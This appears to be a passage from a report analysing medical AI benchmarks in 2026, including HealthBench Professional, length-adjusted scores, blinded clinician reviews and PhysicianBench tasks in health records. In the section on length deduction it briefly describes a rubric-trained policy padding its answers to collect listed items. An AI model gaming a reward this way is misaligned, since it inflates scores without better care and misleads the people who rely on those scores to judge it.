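Eight rollouts form 28 pairs, so judging one prompt's rollouts on all 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons. Checking each criterion separately for each rollout would take 104 verdicts. The difference grows quickly with the number of rollouts.

| Rollouts per prompt | Pairs per criterion | Comparisons, 13 criteria | Separate verdicts, 13 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
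| 8 | 28 | 364 | 104 |
| 16 | 120 | 1,560 | 208 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 26,208 | 832 |

Because the criteria are added gradually, the average over a run with eight rollouts is lower, at 196 comparisons per prompt. Judging each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the answer that comes first, would double these figures. The judge is small enough to keep the computation manageable, and the 4-billion-parameter fiction runs took one to three days on Nvidia A40 processors. However, the judge must process two answers per comparison, which would take a lot of compute if medical replies grow as long as they did in earlier experiments.

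Motwani and colleagues propose comparing rollouts in a tournament, mostly against others of similar strength, instead of comparing every pair. The number of comparisons would then grow roughly with $G\log G$ instead of $G^2$. This would barely reduce the number for eight rollouts, but for 64 it would cut about 2,000 comparisons per criterion to a few hundred.

They also plan to extend the curriculum to long tasks, such as finding sources, summarising them and writing a report. The policy would first practise only the search, with criteria for the search, and then add the later stages along with their criteria. The judge would compare the outputs of the latest stage, while the earlier criteria stayed in the reward. The plan as described has a gap, because a finished report may not show how well the policy chose its sources. Unless the judge also saw the earlier outputs, it would have nothing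 suitable to apply the earlier criteria to.

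## What rubric scores show about medical quality, April to November 2026

Nearly all the medical gains in the training studies were measured on HealthBench or a similar test. These gains help patients only if the criteria, the judge and the choice of conversations reflect what matters in care. In 2026, a harder rubric test, blinded reviews by clinicians and checks on work in health records made it easier to examine the link between test scores and care.

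### A test for clinicians' questions

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version of its chatbot for medical staff in the United States. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that independently reruns medical benchmarks, the new test consists of conversations paired with physicians' rubrics, like HealthBench, but all 525 cases are queries from clinicians.

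The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* lists three kinds of work in the test: consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. OpenAI made the cases difficult on purpose. In about a third of them, physicians had been trying to expose weaknesses in the models, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. The launch scores were:

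| Who wrote the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The physicians had unlimited time and web access. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same as they did, GPT-5.4 alone beat them by 4.4 points, and the clinical product beat them by 15.3. Most of the product's lead therefore came from what OpenAI had added to GPT-5.4. The product includes a clinical search that cites medical literature, which probably helps. But The Decoder notes that nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the gain comes from the clinical setup and how much from the way the benchmark was built.

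Including more cases that are hard for models can understate their lead over physicians. Suppose that 10% of all conversations are hard for models, and that a model scores 70 on ordinary conversations and 30 on hard ones, while physicians score 50 and 40. On a normal mix, the model averages 66 and the physicians 49. If hard conversations make up 35% of the test, the averages are 56 and 46.5, and the model's lead shrinks from 17 points to 9.5. By this reasoning, OpenAI's models might outperform physicians by more on everyday queries than on the test.

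The same selection can distort comparisons between models. The physicians were presumably looking for faults in OpenAI's own models, so the test is somewhat easier for a competitor that makes different mistakes. A model that fails a case by chance will also tend to do better on a second attempt, so a new version can appear to improve on such cases without being any better.

The results could be biased the other way because OpenAI built the test and its own GPT-5.4 is the standard judge. GPT-5.4 therefore probably graded its own answers at launch. Physicians' criteria limit how far a judge can favour its own style, but many are open to interpretation. OpenAI has published the test so that others can check it, and it cites outside evaluations in which its models also rank first. Neither these evaluations nor the published data show how large the two opposing effects are, so the 15-point lead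 does not reliably measure how much better the product is than a physician.

OpenAI also published a much higher figure. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that before the launch, OpenAI's physician advisers tried 6,924 conversations in their daily work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. This is compatible with the lower rubric score, because a safe and accurate response can still miss many of the points in a rubric, and the advisers' everyday questions were probably easier. The remaining 0.4% is about 28 responses, and the percentage doesn't show how serious their faults were.

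### Deducting points for length

Because longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, OpenAI adjusts its scores for length. If $s$ is the raw score on a scale from 0 to 100 and $L$ is the length of the answer in characters, the adjusted score is

$$s_{\text{adj}}=s-c\,\frac{L-2000}{500}$$

where $c$ is the deduction for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Shorter answers gain points at the same rate. To set $c$ for each test, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and measured how the score changed with length, as it explains in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes about a model's safety and abilities.)

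OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra, the company's flagship model, a raw score of 68.2 on HealthBench Professional, with answers averaging 3,185 characters. The excess over 2,000 is 1,185 characters, or 2.37 units of 500. With $c$ at 1.47, the deduction is 3.5 points and the adjusted score is 64.7. The card gives both kinds of score for all versions of the test:

| Test | $c$ | GPT-5.5, raw | GPT-5.5, adjusted | Astra, raw | Astra, adjusted |
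|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 57.2 | 51.8 | 68.2 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 33.8 | 31.5 | 34.2 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 95.7 | 95.6 | 95.4 | 95.5 |

(These are the corrected figures for Astra. OpenAI replaced the original ones on 22 September because it had misconfigured the evaluation.)

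Astra is well ahead on HealthBench Professional both before and after the adjustment. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.5 leads by 1.5 points before the adjustment, but Astra leads by 1.8 points after it.

The adjustment removes the average benefit of writing more, but it penalizes useful text and padding equally. On HealthBench Professional, the penalty for 100 characters is 0.3 points, whether they tell a parent to take a feverish newborn to hospital or contain stock disclaimers. Because $c$ comes from ordinary OpenAI models, it may also be too low for a policy trained on rubrics to include as many listed items as possible. Such a policy could gain more from each extra sentence than it loses.

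Raw scores on HealthBench Hard, the older test, have become misleading. Astra's 34.2 is 12 points below the 46.2 reported for GPT-5 in 2025, and further below the 50.0 that Ye and colleagues reached with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Yet Astra seems unlikely to give worse medical advice than either. Length may explain much of the difference. At 3.92 points per 500 characters, a 12-point gap corresponds to about 1,530 characters. If GPT-5's answers averaged around 3,200 characters, compared with Astra's 1,700, length alone could explain GPT-5's lead. Differences in grading and settings may also have contributed.

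This also affects how to read the results of the training studies. An answer of 8,000 characters would lose 47 points on Hard, more than Astra's whole score, though OpenAI's linear adjustment may not hold for answers that long. Even so, a policy that gains 20 or 30 points on Hard while its answers become several times longer may have improved much less than the raw score suggests.

### Which model, which judge

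OpenAI now believes HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling for the best models, meaning the remaining differences in their scores are largely noise. It recommends HealthBench Professional instead, because gains on that test have better predicted gains on OpenAI's other internal evaluations. It hasn't published those evaluations in the card, so outsiders can't check the claim.

Independent results support the first point. *InclusionMed* ran eight models on HealthBench, from flagships such as Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B. The standard deviation of their scores was at most four points, so *InclusionMed* dropped the test because it did not separate strong models from weak ones.

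Scores on the newer test, HealthBench Professional, are also hard to compare. GPT-5.6 Sol has an adjusted score of 60.5 in the Astra card but 54.0 in the August card, which covers an updated version for ChatGPT. That 6.5-point difference is larger than Astra's 4.2-point lead over the higher Sol score. OpenAI ran the updated version's safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available in ChatGPT, and it may have done the same for the health tests.

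The *InclusionMed* team followed OpenAI's official procedure for its own run, published in November. Each of 22 models answered every case eight times, for a total of 4,200 answers per model, and GPT-5.4 graded them at a low reasoning setting. The original HealthBench uses the older GPT-4.1 as its judge, so points on the two tests are not equivalent. LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, warns that OpenAI's official scores are also not comparable with the HealthBench scores in Anthropic's system cards, but it doesn't explain why.

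### Blinded reviews by clinicians

Clinicians can also compare answers without a rubric. In a *Nature Medicine* study, researchers from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin tested two specialised medical systems, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, and three general models on 100 questions that physicians had asked language models. Twelve clinicians reviewed the answers in random order, without knowing which system had written them. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the general models did better on average and on most individual questions. The specialised systems did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search.

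The researchers also gave the systems 500 exam questions from MedQA and 500 HealthBench items.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

The agreement between HealthBench scores and blinded clinicians' judgments is some of the best evidence that rubric scores reflect something clinicians value. On the HealthBench items, the weakest general model scored 14 points higher than the better specialised system, and the clinicians divided the systems into the same two groups. The groups' scores barely differed on the exam questions, where Claude and OpenEvidence were 0.6 points apart.

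However, the study's five systems fell into two clearly separated groups, so it can't show whether a clinician would notice a lead of three or four points on HealthBench. The reviewers judged written answers and may have favored thorough ones, which the rubrics also reward. GPT-5.2's score of 88 is far above any score OpenAI reports for its newer models on the full HealthBench, so the researchers must have used different items or a different scoring method.

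OpenAI made a similar comparison between physicians and GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default free model in ChatGPT. It asked physicians to answer representative health conversations, and a separate panel of physicians compared their replies with the model's. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated the model higher on accuracy, communication and completeness, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*. The model also missed fewer warning signs and asked for needed context more often. OpenAI had not published these results for outside review.

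On HealthBench Professional, the same model has an adjusted score of 38.4, below the physicians' 43.7. The two results are compatible because one comes from typical health conversations and the other from professional queries chosen for difficulty. Whether a model "outperforms physicians" can therefore depend on which conversations the tester picks.

### What an average leaves out

A single score can also hide poor results on the cases that matter most. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an analysis in *BMJ Mental Health*, identified 332 mental health conversations in the original HealthBench. (Flathers and colleagues had found 610, so the boundaries of the field depend on who draws them.) The coverage within those 332 was very uneven:

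| Topic | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Postpartum depression | 26.8% | 89 |
| Suicidal crisis | 4.5% | 15 |
| Eating disorders | 1.5% | 5 |
| Psychosis | 0.9% | 3 |

Suppose a model normally scores 0.60 but scores 0 in all 15 conversations about a suicidal crisis. Its mental health average falls by 0.027, which could easily be mistaken for noise. Its average over all 5,000 conversations falls by less than 0.002, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would have no reason to investigate.

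Reporting mental health separately would therefore help only a little. In the analysis, the tested systems' mental health scores differed from their overall scores by −0.034 to +0.047, and more common topics still dominate the mental health averages. The article calls for results by subgroup and by type of failure, with human experts' performance as a reference point. A better report on psychosis would also need more data, since three conversations can't support any conclusion about how a model handles it.

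HealthBench Professional has its own uneven results. For the ten models that ranked highest in its overall index, the *InclusionMed* team sorted the cases by specialty and by the skill they require. The median scores were:

| Type of case | Median score |
|---|---|
| Patient communication | 69.1 |
| Medical understanding | 60.5 |
| Evidence-based medicine | 58.7 |
| Clinical decision-making | 55.5 |
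| Safety and ethics | 48.8 |
| Medical calculation | 47.0 |

All ten models did better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions. Scores varied most in safety and ethics, where Astra scored 62.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 21.0. The two were much closer in medical understanding, at 63.7 and 59.5, so a model can know nearly as much medicine as another and handle safety far worse. Psychiatry had the lowest median score of any specialty, at 49.4.

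Some of these categories are small. The project's five benchmarks contain only 32 patient communication tasks in total, so the highest median in the table rests on few cases. The team also counted an answer as a failure if a provider's safety filter still blocked it after ten retries. Low scores on sensitive subjects may therefore partly reflect the filters rather than the models' medical judgement.

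The team also grouped the criteria by what they check, and the models did worst on gathering information and asking for clarification. They met a median of 66.1% of the criteria weight there, compared with 72.4% for medical accuracy. HealthBench's physicians had disagreed most on the context-seeking theme, so the models' weakest area is probably also one of the hardest to grade.

### Checking the work itself

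Physicians do more than describe the right treatment. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 tasks in an electronic health record system.

The tasks come from real cases in which a primary care physician asked a specialist for written advice, and they cover 21 specialties. A model has to find the relevant facts in the patient's record, decide what to do, enter prescriptions or referrals, and write a note. Each task takes 27 actions on average. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks.

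Liu and colleagues divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints and used three kinds of grading:

- A program inspects the record to see, for instance, whether the model prescribed the right drug at the right dose and frequency.
- For calculated values, such as a stroke risk score, a language model extracts the figure from the note and a program compares it with the correct one.
- A language model grades reasoning and documentation against a rubric, with pass, partial and fail as the possible results.

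The first kind avoids much of the trouble with rubric rewards, because a persuasive sentence about a prescription earns no credit if the prescription isn't in the record. A task counts as complete only if the model passes every checkpoint. GPT-5.5, the best of the 12 models that Liu and colleagues tested, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt but only 28% on all three attempts, which means it often failed to repeat a success.

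Newer models have improved on this. In November, *InclusionMed* reported 62% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 61% for Claude Opus 5.5. The next table lists the PhysicianBench results of its ten highest-ranked models beside their scores for clinical decision-making on HealthBench Professional.

| Model | Clinical decisions, rubric score | Record tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.6 | 46% |
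| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.9 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.5 | 62% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 57.5 | 41% |
| Grok 4.7 | 53.5 | 47% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.8 | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.2 | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | 48.8 | 33% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 41.9 | 53% |

The ten models' rankings by rubric score and on the record tasks are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about −0.02. Astra has the highest rubric score but comes seventh on the record tasks, behind Qwen3.8 Max, which has the lowest rubric score. The rubric score would have been a poor guide for a hospital choosing one of these models to work in its records.

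Two features of the data exaggerate the mismatch. The ten models have the best averages over five benchmarks, including these two, so a model that was weak on one had to be strong on others to make the list. This selection by itself tends to hide a positive relationship. Each model also attempted each record task only once, so a result near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

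Scores also depend on how the points are combined. Together, the ten models failed 912 of 6,700 checkpoints, a pass rate of 86%, but completed only about half of the tasks. A rubric that gave credit for each checkpoint would give a score near 86%. The task completion rate may matter more to a patient, since a correct diagnosis and a well-written note don't make up for a prescription at the wrong dose. The models did worst at entering orders and taking other actions, with a median failure rate of 17.4%, compared with 4.9% for finding data.

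*PhysicianBench* doesn't test conversation with patients. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) adds this, using simulated patients built from real hospital cases. The models have to interpret a physician's indirect requests, use the record system and deal with ambiguous statements from the patient. Even the strongest models were far from reliable, and coordinating these tasks was one of their main difficulties.

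### Law and finance

Law and finance also have large expert-written rubrics. *PRBench* (2025) covers both fields with more than 1,100 tasks and over 19,000 criteria, about 17 per task. Models often reached conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning and fell short of the diligence each profession expects. Even when a conclusion is right, a client may be unable to rely on it if the reasoning omits an exception or an assumption. Rubrics can detect omissions that a check of the final answer would miss. But as in medicine, a score for a written answer doesn't show whether the client who followed it won the case or avoided a loss.

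### From scores to patients

None of these evaluations followed patients to see whether they recovered sooner, avoided harm or got to hospital in time, so they can't show that a model with a higher rubric score leads to better outcomes. *InclusionMed* says that clinical use requires a separate assessment of clinical benefit.

A higher rubric score might not lead to better care. A physician may already know what the model suggests, or may accept a mistake that the model states confidently. A parent may read the advice to go to hospital and still decide to wait. The score is the same in each case because the judge grades only the answer.

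A direct test would randomly assign patients or clinicians to models with different rubric scores and compare the patients' outcomes. Serious harm is uncommon, so such a trial would have to be large. Researchers would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed emergencies from 2% to 1%. A smaller trial could measure an earlier step, such as whether parents who were told to have a feverish newborn examined that day did so.
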